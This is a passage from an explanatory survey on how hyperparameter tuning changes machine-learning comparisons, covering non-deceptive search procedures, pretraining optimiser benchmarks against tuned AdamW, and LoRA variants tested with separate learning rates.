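B*p = Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p

Suppose the demon could deceive the sceptic, so that ◇ₜB*p and ◇ₜB*¬p both hold. Because it can get the sceptic to conclude p, it can reach results at which ¬◇ₜB¬p is true. But the demon can always erase its results and start again, so it can still reach anything it could reach at the beginning. Since it can't reach B¬p from these results, it couldn't reach B¬p at the beginning either. Yet the demon can also get the sceptic to conclude ¬p, and the sceptic does so only when B does, so the demon could reach B¬p at the beginning. This is a contradiction, so the demon can't deceive the sceptic.

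The drawback is that the sceptic concludes nothing if the demon could make B conclude either claim. The definition is also impractical as it stands, because applying it would require knowing the result of every search the demon might run.

### A random search with a guarantee

Cooper and colleagues therefore designed a version that a researcher can carry out. The researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and has an ordinary reasoner judge each group separately. The researcher concludes p only if all R groups support it.

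Their Theorem 1 gives the number of groups needed to rule out deception, provided that the allowed search distributions are similar enough. For any two allowed distributions μ and ν, and any set S of configurations, there must be a fixed number γ such that μ(S) ≤ e^γ · ν(S). With time measured in trials, the procedure is then non-deceptive if

R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

The reason is that changing the distribution multiplies the probability of any outcome for a group of K trials by at most e^(γK). Let Q be the highest probability, over all allowed distributions, that a group supports p, and Q′ the highest probability that it supports ¬p. No group can support both, and it follows that Q + Q′ ≤ 2/(1 + e^(−γK)). At least one of the two is therefore below 1 by a fixed margin. If it is Q, all R groups support p with probability at most Q^R, which shrinks exponentially as R grows, and the demon needs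 at least KR/Q^R trials on average. With enough groups, that exceeds t. (One line of the published proof has an inequality the wrong way round, but the fact that 1 + x ≥ 2ˣ for x between 0 and 1 repairs it without changing the bound.)

The number of trials the honest researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, but exponentially with γK. Suppose each group has K = 10 trials and the demon has a budget of 10,000 trials. If γ is 0.1, no allowed distribution makes any set of configurations more than about 11% likelier than another allowed distribution does, and the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If one distribution can make a set twice as likely as another does, the researcher needs 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials, which is more than the demon has.

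The condition on γ is also strict. If two researchers both search uniformly but one range extends slightly further than the other, one of them can draw configurations that the other never draws, so no finite γ exists. The theorem therefore can't be used to settle a dispute between someone who fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ and someone who searches from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ unless they first agree on a range.

### What the defended search found

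Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version on CIFAR-10. A preliminary search over ε from 10⁻¹² to 10¹² led them to a final range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They ran 200 random trials of each optimiser, then drew 11 sets of results at random and took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. They drew a conclusion only if the share of verdicts in its favour reached a threshold:

| Claim | Share against the claim | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
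|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD beats Adam | 0.788 | reject | no conclusion | no conclusion |
| Heavy Ball beats Adam | 0.832 | reject | reject | no conclusion |

This version no longer requires every group to agree, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. The shares also depend on how wide each optimiser's search space was. About a third of the Heavy Ball runs ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Heavy Ball's learning rate and momentum ranged up to almost 1. None of the Adam runs failed, because the search kept α/ε between 0.5 and 0.7. When each Adam run is paired with a Heavy Ball run, as in the published logs, Adam wins every pair in which Heavy Ball failed, but Heavy Ball wins about 60% of the rest. With ε this large, Adam is effectively Heavy Ball, so the second row of the table mostly compares two search spaces for the same optimiser.

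Tuning normally keeps only the best run, and ranking the methods that way gives a different order. The highest test accuracies were 92.44% for Heavy Ball, 92.33% for SGD and 92.14% for Adam. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each score has a standard error of about 0.27 points, and these differences are too small to rank the three. The original two-point gap is gone, but the results don't show that Adam is better.

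### Who decides which ranges are reasonable?

Cooper and colleagues say their guarantee concerns consistency, not truth. A reasoner who concludes "SGD beats Adam" whatever the results is non-deceptive by their definition, because no demon could make that reasoner conclude the opposite. The guarantee is useful only if the reasoner responds sensibly to evidence and the allowed search spaces include the settings that matter. Cooper and colleagues defer to the field on which search spaces are reasonable, writing that this is "ultimately a function of what the ML community accepts".

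A useful rule of thumb is to widen each range until performance starts to get worse, but it works only for settings that are varied. Wilson and colleagues followed it for the learning rate but held ε fixed, so they missed the configurations that closed the gap between the methods.

Giving every optimiser the same ranges can also bias the comparison. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can have different units, so equal ranges may suit one optimiser and exclude the good values of another. They chose separate ranges using preliminary experiments, and concede that their first guesses drew on experience that is hard to quantify. Better search algorithms don't remove this difficulty. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, observe that such algorithms replace the problem of finding good settings with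 that of finding a good search space, which still depends on expert intuition.

Optimisers designed to work without a hand-picked learning rate should leave fewer settings to choose. Kasimbeg and colleagues tested such optimisers, using one fixed configuration of each across eight varied training tasks. The optimisers performed poorly with the default values from their original papers. A search for settings that worked across all eight tasks improved some of them a lot, but the best still finished slightly behind a version of Adam that had gone through a similar search. Someone also still had to choose how long to train and how the learning rate should fall during training.

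## Do new optimisers for language models still win when the old one is tuned?

Most large language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and researchers keep proposing faster replacements. Speed matters because pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, can account for most of the computation a large model requires. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten such proposals, nine of which were reported to be at least twice as fast as AdamW. When they tuned AdamW properly, they found a much smaller advantage.

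AdamW takes an Adam step and also shrinks every weight slightly. With learning rate α and weight-decay strength d, one step changes a weight w by

−α · m / (√v + ε) − α · d · w

where m and v are again running averages of the gradient and its square. The second term removes a fraction αd of the weight.

Adam and AdamW scale each weight's step separately, whereas matrix-based optimisers such as Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix. Suppose the averaged gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 5 and the input (1, −1) by 1. If Adam divides each entry by its own size, it gets a matrix of ones, which multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so on this step the layer would learn nothing about the difference between its inputs. Muon sets both multipliers to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer learns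 equally about both directions.

Soap, another matrix-based optimiser, builds on an older method called Shampoo. It rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam there and rotates the result back.

### What a "2× speed-up" means

A 2× speed-up usually means that the new optimiser reaches a given loss with half as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as AdamW. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different numbers of training tokens, then used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's final loss. If the other optimiser used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3×.

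This measure turns small differences in loss into large speed-ups. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss may scale with compute to the power of only −0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to roughly a 40% change in compute, so if AdamW is even slightly under-tuned, a new optimiser can look like a major advance.

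Saving tokens doesn't always save time either. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) trained a 760-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate for each optimiser. For the same number of steps, Muon took 1.15 times as long as AdamW and Soap took 2.31 times as long. Soap finished with a lower loss than AdamW, but took 2.15 times as long to reach AdamW's final loss. Wen and colleagues mainly count tokens, because good implementations can reduce the overhead per step to under 10%.

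### The under-tuned recipe

Many of the papers that proposed new optimisers took their AdamW settings from OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate and sped up AdamW's training of a 100-million-parameter model by up to 2×. A new optimiser that was no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast.

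Their full benchmark, which first appeared in 2025 and was revised in October 2026, covers eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training data ranges from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget.

The researchers tuned one setting at a time, trying every value on a grid and keeping a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change helped enough to keep. In one AdamW search, doubling the warm-up (the initial steps during which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Most baselines get far less tuning than this, although the search can miss settings that only work in combination.

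In the benchmark, no optimiser was more than 1.4× as fast as tuned AdamW. Matrix-based optimisers were about 1.3× as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, while optimisers that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2×. The original Soap paper was one of the few that had tuned AdamW separately, and its claim of a 1.4× speedup was the closest to the benchmark's results.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1×, which was no clear improvement on NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. After the longest training runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98% on ten tests of language understanding. If each Muon step took 15% longer, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, training would take slightly longer overall despite a 1.1× saving in tokens.

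### Why shared settings aren't neutral

Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimiser that stores less information than AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. A comparison that uses 0.1 for both favours AdamW.

A rough calculation explains most of this difference. Lion moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate. AdamW's steps are smaller, because noisy gradients partly cancel in m but their squares don't cancel in v. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, use a formula that puts the typical AdamW step at √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, times the learning rate when momentum is set to the usual 0.9. To move the weights as far as AdamW does, Lion needs a learning rate about 4.4 times smaller. Since each step removes a fraction αd of a weight, Lion's d must then be 4.4 times larger to remove the same fraction.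 This predicts a best d of 0.44, not far from the benchmark's 0.6.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured how misleading shared settings can be by comparing ordinary Muon with a variant whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. The variant's compute saving was 1.52× with shared settings but only 1.03× when both were tuned. The shared weight decay was too strong for both, but it harmed the variant less because the variant applied 27% less of it over a whole run. The models had only 1.9 million active parameters. In two further experiments, the variant's advantage after tuning grew with model size, but each experiment used a single random seed, and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin searched.

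### Rankings that reverse before training ends

The winner can also depend on when researchers measure the loss. A training run normally starts with a high learning rate and lowers it towards zero. While the rate is high, the weights jump around, which adds to the loss. Suppose this adds 0.05 to optimiser A's loss and 0.12 to optimiser B's, and that without it their losses would be 3.10 and 3.06. A has the lower loss while the rate is high (3.15 against 3.18), but B has the lower loss once the rate reaches zero (3.06 against 3.10), even if neither model has learned anything more.

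In the benchmark, loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. Changing only the weight decay could also make the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

Even among finished runs, the best optimiser can depend on the length of training. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it at eight times that amount. On a model with 300 million parameters, Soap also beat Muon at sixteen times that amount.

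### A rival benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time, training 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The best optimisers on a model with 720 million parameters were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of gradients to AdamW, and Mars, which is designed to reduce the noise in each gradient. Both beat Muon. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, but they found Mars clearly slower than Muon, which conflicts with this result.

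Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The rival study did its most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, whereas their own batches had at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour optimisers that reduce noise.

I don't think this explanation works for Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as batches grew, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Mars also did well on the 720-million-parameter model, where the batches contained about a million tokens.

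For that model, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates instead. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues' own searches on a model with 520 million parameters generally favoured 0.004 to 0.008. They also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for the layer that turns tokens into vectors. This explanation is more convincing, but confirming it would take a rerun of the 720-million-parameter comparison with higher learning rates, which nobody seems to have published. Semenov and colleagues don't seem to have replied.

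There is better evidence that batch size can change optimiser rankings in general. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers at each of four batch sizes, always training on about 1.7 billion tokens. Soap was best from 128,000 to a million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 in loss. At two million it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. The comparison included neither Mars nor AdEMAMix, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the two benchmarks.

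With a fixed amount of training text, larger batches mean fewer steps but less noise in each. An optimiser that amplifies weak directions in the gradient makes faster progress per step, but it also amplifies the noise in those directions, so it gains more from large batches. Dang and colleagues proved for a simple two-dimensional problem that changing the batch size can therefore reverse the ranking of two optimisers, even when both have their best possible settings.

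They also tried 216 rules for adjusting the settings of a Muon-trained language model to a new batch size. The best rule overall kept the learning rates fixed and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For image classification, the best rule raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size. A researcher who tunes at one batch size and applies a standard rule at another may therefore under-tune one of the optimisers.

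### Does the advantage really shrink with model size?

Qiu and colleagues suspect that Muon's advantage fades in larger models because researchers scale its settings badly. A full search on a large model takes too much compute, so researchers usually tune a small model and use a rule to adjust the settings for the larger one. If the rule works better for AdamW than for Muon, Muon's settings will fall further short of the best ones as models grow.

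They took their learning-rate rules from a principle called μP, which requires a training step to change each layer's output by about the same amount whatever the layer's width. Each output sums contributions from all the inputs. An Adam step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate α, and these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so the output changes by about α times the width. Adam's learning rate should therefore be proportional to 1/width. Muon fixes the overall strength of the matrix of changes instead of the size of each entry, so in a hidden layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, its learning rate can stay the same as the width grows.

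For weight decay, they found by experiment that the fraction removed per step, αd, worked best when it also fell as 1/width. AdamW's α already falls this way, so its d can stay constant. Muon's α stays constant, so its d has to fall. If the width triples from 512 to 1,536 and d stays the same, AdamW has about the right amount of decay and Muon has three times the right amount.

With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4× as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay both followed the 1/width rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. For all four optimisers, Qiu and colleagues also tried doubling and halving the predicted settings on the larger models, and never got a better result.

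Wen and colleagues may not have made the same mistake. They predicted the settings for 1.2 billion parameters from the best settings at twelve combinations of smaller models and data, and for AdamW the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of that from a full search. But they checked this only for AdamW. They also adjusted AdamW's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size as models grew, but only Muon's learning rate. Muon's d therefore stayed fixed, which Qiu and colleagues warn against, although a lower learning rate could have partly compensated.

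They fixed a setting because a single value had stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six of their initial tuning experiments. At a loss of about 3, Qiu and colleagues' exponent implies that a gap of 0.0064 is equivalent to roughly 4% of compute. That is too small to turn 1.3× into 1.1×. To explain that drop, Muon's settings would have to be noticeably worse at 1.2 billion parameters than in the smaller experiments.

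Qiu and colleagues also used smaller batches and trained only on the Chinchilla amount of data, while Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up grows with more data. Both differences should have made Wen and colleagues' figure the higher one, which makes the conflict harder to explain, so I think badly scaled settings are a likely cause of at least part of the decline.

μP has limits of its own. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found that with Adam, most of the fall in loss comes from a few directions that behave almost identically at every width. The best learning rate for a small model therefore tends to suit a large one. With Muon, the fall is spread over many more directions, which gives less reason to expect the best learning rate to carry over.

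*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents a way to keep more of Muon's advantage. With ordinary weight decay, Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters was again only about 1.1×. It rose to between 1.2× and 1.3× with Hyperball, a method that instead fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each step.

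Modern language models rescale the signals between layers, so the overall size of a weight matrix affects the output much less than its direction. A step of a given size turns a small matrix more than a large one, so weight decay, which shrinks the weights, mainly controls how fast they turn. Fixing the size of each matrix lets the learning rate control the speed of turning directly. With sizes fixed, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across model widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 under weight decay.

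| Comparison | Parameters | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, benchmark | 0.1 billion | 1.3× to 1.4× |
| Wen and colleagues, benchmark | 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues, separate rules | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4× |
| Qiu and colleagues, AdamW's rule for Muon | 1.4 billion | below 1.1× |
| Wen and colleagues, follow-up, weight decay | 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |
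| Wen and colleagues, follow-up, Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× |

The follow-up suggests that the decline isn't inevitable with Muon. But the last row compares Muon plus Hyperball with AdamW alone, and Hyperball can also be applied to AdamW's step. On a public benchmark for small models, AdamW with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary AdamW in 13% fewer steps. Some of the 1.2× to 1.3× may therefore be due to Hyperball rather than Muon.

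### Results from larger models

Wen and colleagues also predict that Muon will fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the prediction comes from separate curves for the two optimisers, fitted to 16 runs in total. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues showed in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) that such separate fits are unstable. When they left out one run at a time, one of AdamW's coefficients came out at 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Very different coefficients can fit the observed runs almost equally well but give different predictions for much larger models.

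Other fits don't show the new optimiser's advantage declining. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a target loss. The two loss curves fell at nearly the same rate, so Muon's advantage stayed roughly constant over the range tested.

In the follow-up by Wen and colleagues, Muon with Hyperball finished an 8-billion-parameter run with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. This is some evidence against the 7-billion prediction, but it doesn't test it directly, because the prediction was for Muon with weight decay. The team chose both optimisers' hyperparameters by hand rather than through a systematic search.

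The largest comparison comes from Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, on 3 trillion tokens. When both optimisers used batches of 25 million tokens, Muon had the lower training loss. It averaged 82.5% on mathematics tests against AdamW's 79.7%, while their coding averages were within 0.01 points of each other. On a model with 72 billion parameters, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and still reached a lower loss. It scored 63.5% on coding against AdamW's 59.0%, but only 80.8% on mathematics against AdamW's 84.0%.

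Khona and colleagues gave both optimisers a weight decay of 0.1 and converted learning rates between them by matching the typical size of a step, rather than tuning each one separately. Qiu and colleagues consider that conversion incorrect for Muon. Since 0.1 is the conventional weight decay for AdamW, the shared settings seem more likely to have hurt Muon than helped it. Muon's good results are therefore some evidence that it keeps an advantage at this scale, at least with very large batches. They don't show how large that advantage would be if each optimiser were tuned separately, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for models this large.

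## Do variants of low-rank fine-tuning beat the original when each gets its own learning rate?

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of a particular task takes far less compute than pretraining it, so researchers can tune the hyperparameters of every method they compare. In 2026 two groups did this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to fine-tune a large language model with limited computing resources, and for many variants whose inventors had reported higher scores than LoRA's. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, most of the variants' advantage disappeared.

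LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA computes

Wx + s·BAx

Training adjusts only the matrices A and B, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

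PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest components of W, the directions in which W stretches its input most, and freezes the rest of W. DoRA trains the length of each column of the weight matrix separately from its direction. LoRA-GA computes the gradient for W before training and sets A and B so that the first step resembles a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The reported gains were large. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 53.07% with PiSSA and 42.30% with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, 72.86% and 67.70% on Mistral-7B, and 77.94% and 74.90% on Gemma-7B. Both methods used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ throughout. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported gain of 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense reasoning.

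### A separate search for each method

Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with nine variants on maths, coding, commonsense reasoning and instruction following, using four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They tried about four learning rates for every factor of ten, and for some models and tasks they also varied the batch size, rank and length of training. The methods' best scores were usually within one or two points of each other. On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, all ten were within 0.84 points.

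Only that test and one on commonsense reasoning included all nine variants. Most of the other tests covered four, and the instruction-following test compared only LoRA and DoRA. There is therefore much better evidence about PiSSA and DoRA than about LoRA-GA.

These are some of the Qwen3-0.6B maths scores, in percent:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁶ | 21.48 | 38.13 | PiSSA by 16.65 |
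| 2×10⁻⁵ | 48.37 | 49.43 | PiSSA by 1.06 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 49.60 | 43.84 | LoRA by 5.76 |
| 1.1×10⁻³ | 40.76 | 27.18 | LoRA by 13.58 |

PiSSA did best at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and LoRA at ten times that rate, but their best scores differ by only 0.17 points. A researcher who ran both at the same rate could have found PiSSA much better than LoRA, much worse, or anywhere in between, depending on the rate.

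Lee and colleagues also ran LLaMA-2-7B with the learning rate and batch size from the PiSSA paper. Here the scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems:

| Method | With the PiSSA paper's settings | Best score found | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | 29.84 | 35.83 | 5.99 |
| LoRA | 22.69 | 35.91 | 13.22 |

At the original settings, PiSSA leads LoRA by 7.15 points (first column), close to the 6.4-point lead in the scores that Meng and colleagues published for the same two tests. But the original learning rate was too low for both methods, and it lowered LoRA's scores by more than twice as much. LoRA lost 7.23 points more than PiSSA, which accounts for PiSSA's whole lead. LoRA's final advantage of 0.08 points is too small to be meaningful, since these are single runs.

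### Twenty variants at eight learning rates

He, Ye and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, with more variants but only one random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and 20 variants at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and LoRA only 52.82%. But LoRA's best score across all the rates was 75.51%, higher than the best scores of most variants. The top variant, LoRA+, which trains matrix B at 16 times the learning rate of matrix A, reached 75.59%.

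GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so LoRA+ leads by a single problem. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is far too small to explain LoRA-GA's lead at the lowest learning rate but large enough to make the order of the best methods mostly meaningless.

The scaling factor s can have a similar effect to the learning rate. At a rank of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, LoRA scored 72.02% with s = 2 and 61.87% with s = 0.125. LoRA-GA scored 70.66%, so whether it beat LoRA depended on the s used for LoRA. Raising the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁴ brought LoRA with the smaller s up to 76.12%, close to the 76.57% it reached with the larger s. Using a learning rate from another paper with a different s therefore in effect changes the learning rate.

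RaSA, a variant that shares part of its matrices between layers, did seem to beat LoRA clearly on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. It averaged 81.37 at its best learning rate, compared with 79.66 for LoRA. Each average, however, uses one learning rate for all nine tasks. LoRA did better on several tasks at 5×10⁻⁴, but its training failed completely on another task at that rate, which ruined the average.

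He et al. published the score for every task at every learning rate, so we can choose a separate rate for each task. One of the nine tasks, WNLI, has only 71 test examples, and RaSA's score on it matches that of many failed runs. With WNLI left out and the best rate chosen for each other task, LoRA averages 85.06 and RaSA 84.86. Both averages are slightly inflated because the rates were chosen by test score, but this helps both methods.

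### Why the best learning rates differ

The usual explanation is curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate α changes w to

(1 − αλ)w

With α = 1/λ, one step reaches the minimum. With α above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

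Suppose one method has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second reaches the minimum in one step, while the first still has 90% of the distance to go. Raising the learning rate to 1 takes the first to the minimum in one step but makes the second jump from w to −9w. A real model has many directions with different curvatures, and the largest curvature limits how high the learning rate can go.

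The curvature of the loss at the start of training can differ between variants, even though they all start from the same pretrained model. If A and B are single numbers a and b, the correction is their product, ab. A small change to b changes the product by a times as much, and a small change to a changes it by b times as much, so the largest curvature grows roughly with a² + b². LoRA starts with b at zero. PiSSA starts both numbers from the strongest components of W, which makes the loss more sensitive to changes in a and b.

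Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, for one type of weight matrix in each layer. They included three other variants that change the starting values. Init[AB] starts both matrices with random values, MiLoRA uses the weakest components of W, and OLoRA uses a different factorisation of W.

| Variant | Largest curvature compared with LoRA | Best learning rate compared with LoRA |
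|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18 times lower |

Curvature predicts the order of the best learning rates well, but not their exact values. If the relationship were exact, OLoRA and LoRA-GA would need a rate up to 100 times lower. PiSSA's best rate was ten times lower than LoRA's on Qwen3-0.6B, but only about two to three times lower on Gemma-3-1B and LLaMA-2-7B at the same rank. This mismatch isn't surprising, because the 2/λ limit applies to plain gradient descent and these experiments used AdamW, which rescales every step. Initial curvature also can't explain differences between LoRA and DoRA, because it is the same for both.

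He and colleagues explain LoRA-GA's early lead by its initial gradients, which are about 100 times larger than LoRA's. That can't be the whole reason, because AdamW largely cancels the size of the gradient. In the example with two numbers, AdamW changes a and b by about α each, so their product changes by up to about α(|a| + |b|). Larger starting values therefore move the model further at the same learning rate, which helps when the rate is too low but hurts when it is too high.

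### How 64 papers set the learning rate

Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers that proposed variants of LoRA and compared them with the original on text-generating language models. Most of the papers had appeared at major conferences or in journals. The audit lists 46 as using a fixed learning rate, and only one, the FourierFT paper, varied all three main settings (learning rate, batch size and rank).

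The audit was fairly strict. A paper counted as tuning the learning rate only if it tried at least three values for the LoRA baseline, so the 46 include the LoRA-GA paper, which tried two. Tuning on an older type of model didn't count either. The audit shows that most of these papers couldn't have detected a false gain, but not how many of the reported gains were false, since a fixed rate could happen to suit LoRA.

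Newer work still compares variants at a shared learning rate. In August, *LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) proposed a variant that estimates the gradient over several steps instead of one. They report that it beats the strongest competing method by 1.03 points on GSM8K, using a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ for the main comparison. They kept the optimiser settings the same "to ensure a fair comparison". But a shared rate can favour one method, as it did in the optimiser comparisons, and a one-point gain is small compared with the learning-rate effects above.

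### What is left for the variants

Some variants may have a small advantage at particular ranks. On Gemma-3-1B, DoRA beat LoRA by 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on coding at rank 8. PiSSA trailed LoRA on maths by up to 1.67 points at ranks up to 32, but led by 0.33 at rank 256. Init[AB] did best at medium ranks, with a lead of 0.52 points on maths at rank 128. Each score is an average of three runs, and the spread between runs gives Init[AB]'s lead a standard error of about 0.5 points, so it could easily be chance.

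Coding scores for LLaMA-2-7B varied more, but didn't consistently favour the variants. At rank 8, LoRA came first, 2.3 points ahead of the weakest variant, DoRA. At rank 128 with batches of 128 examples, LoRA came last, 1.75 points behind Init[AB]. These were single runs, and one of the two coding tests has only about 160 problems, so scores on it have a standard error of more than 3 points.

Comparing ranks fairly requires a separate learning-rate search at each rank. LoRA's best learning rate on Gemma-3-1B was 5.6 times higher at rank 4 than at rank 256. A researcher who used one learning rate for every rank could wrongly conclude that LoRA stops improving as rank rises, and that a variant is needed to use the extra parameters.

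LoRA-One, a successor to LoRA-GA, may be an exception to the general result. Lee and colleagues didn't test it, but they note that the LoRA-One paper reports a gain of about 2% on a Llama model after a thorough search over learning rates. In a study by He and colleagues that included LoRA-One, no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.08 points on GSM8K. The two results come from different models and settings, so LoRA-One could still have a real advantage in some settings.

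A variant could also be useful because it needs less tuning, even if its best score is no higher. The strongest candidate is MoSLoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix between LoRA's A and B matrices. On GLUE, its average stayed between 78.2 and 79.6 for learning rates from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. LoRA peaked at almost the same average but fell to 68.7 at 5×10⁻⁴ and 43.6 at 10⁻³. MoSLoRA did not help at low rates, and scored 2.3 points below LoRA at 10⁻⁵.

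The evidence for PiSSA is weaker. On Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64, PiSSA reached at least 18.5% accuracy, about 90% of the best score, at four learning rates, and LoRA did so at three. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two methods had about equally wide ranges of good learning rates.

LoRA-GA seemed to cope better with large batches. When He and colleagues raised the batch size to 256, LoRA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA's held up. They attribute this to LoRA-GA's larger initial gradients, which reduce its need for frequent updates. But they kept the learning rate at 5×10⁻⁵, already half the best rate for LoRA in their main sweep. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate on Gemma-3-1B rose from 2×10⁻⁴ with batches of 16 to 1.1×10⁻³ with batches of 128. If the best rate also rises with batch size on Llama-3.1-8B, 5×10⁻⁵ was even further below it with the larger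 batches, and retuning might recover much of LoRA's lost accuracy.

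## How often are baselines under-tuned, and where has tuning overturned a ranking?

Audits in other fields find gaps like those in the LoRA papers, but most can check only what papers report about tuning, which may differ from what the researchers did.

### What papers report about tuning

Dodge and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded what each one reported about its experiments:

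| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| At least some of the best settings | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

A reader of a typical paper could copy the winning settings but couldn't tell whether they came from five trials or five hundred.

Dodge and colleagues turned these items into a checklist, and the main language-processing conferences began to require it in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of the ten items they could compare with 2018, eight had become more common. At least half of the submissions claimed to give the hyperparameter ranges searched, but fewer than half claimed to give the number of trials.

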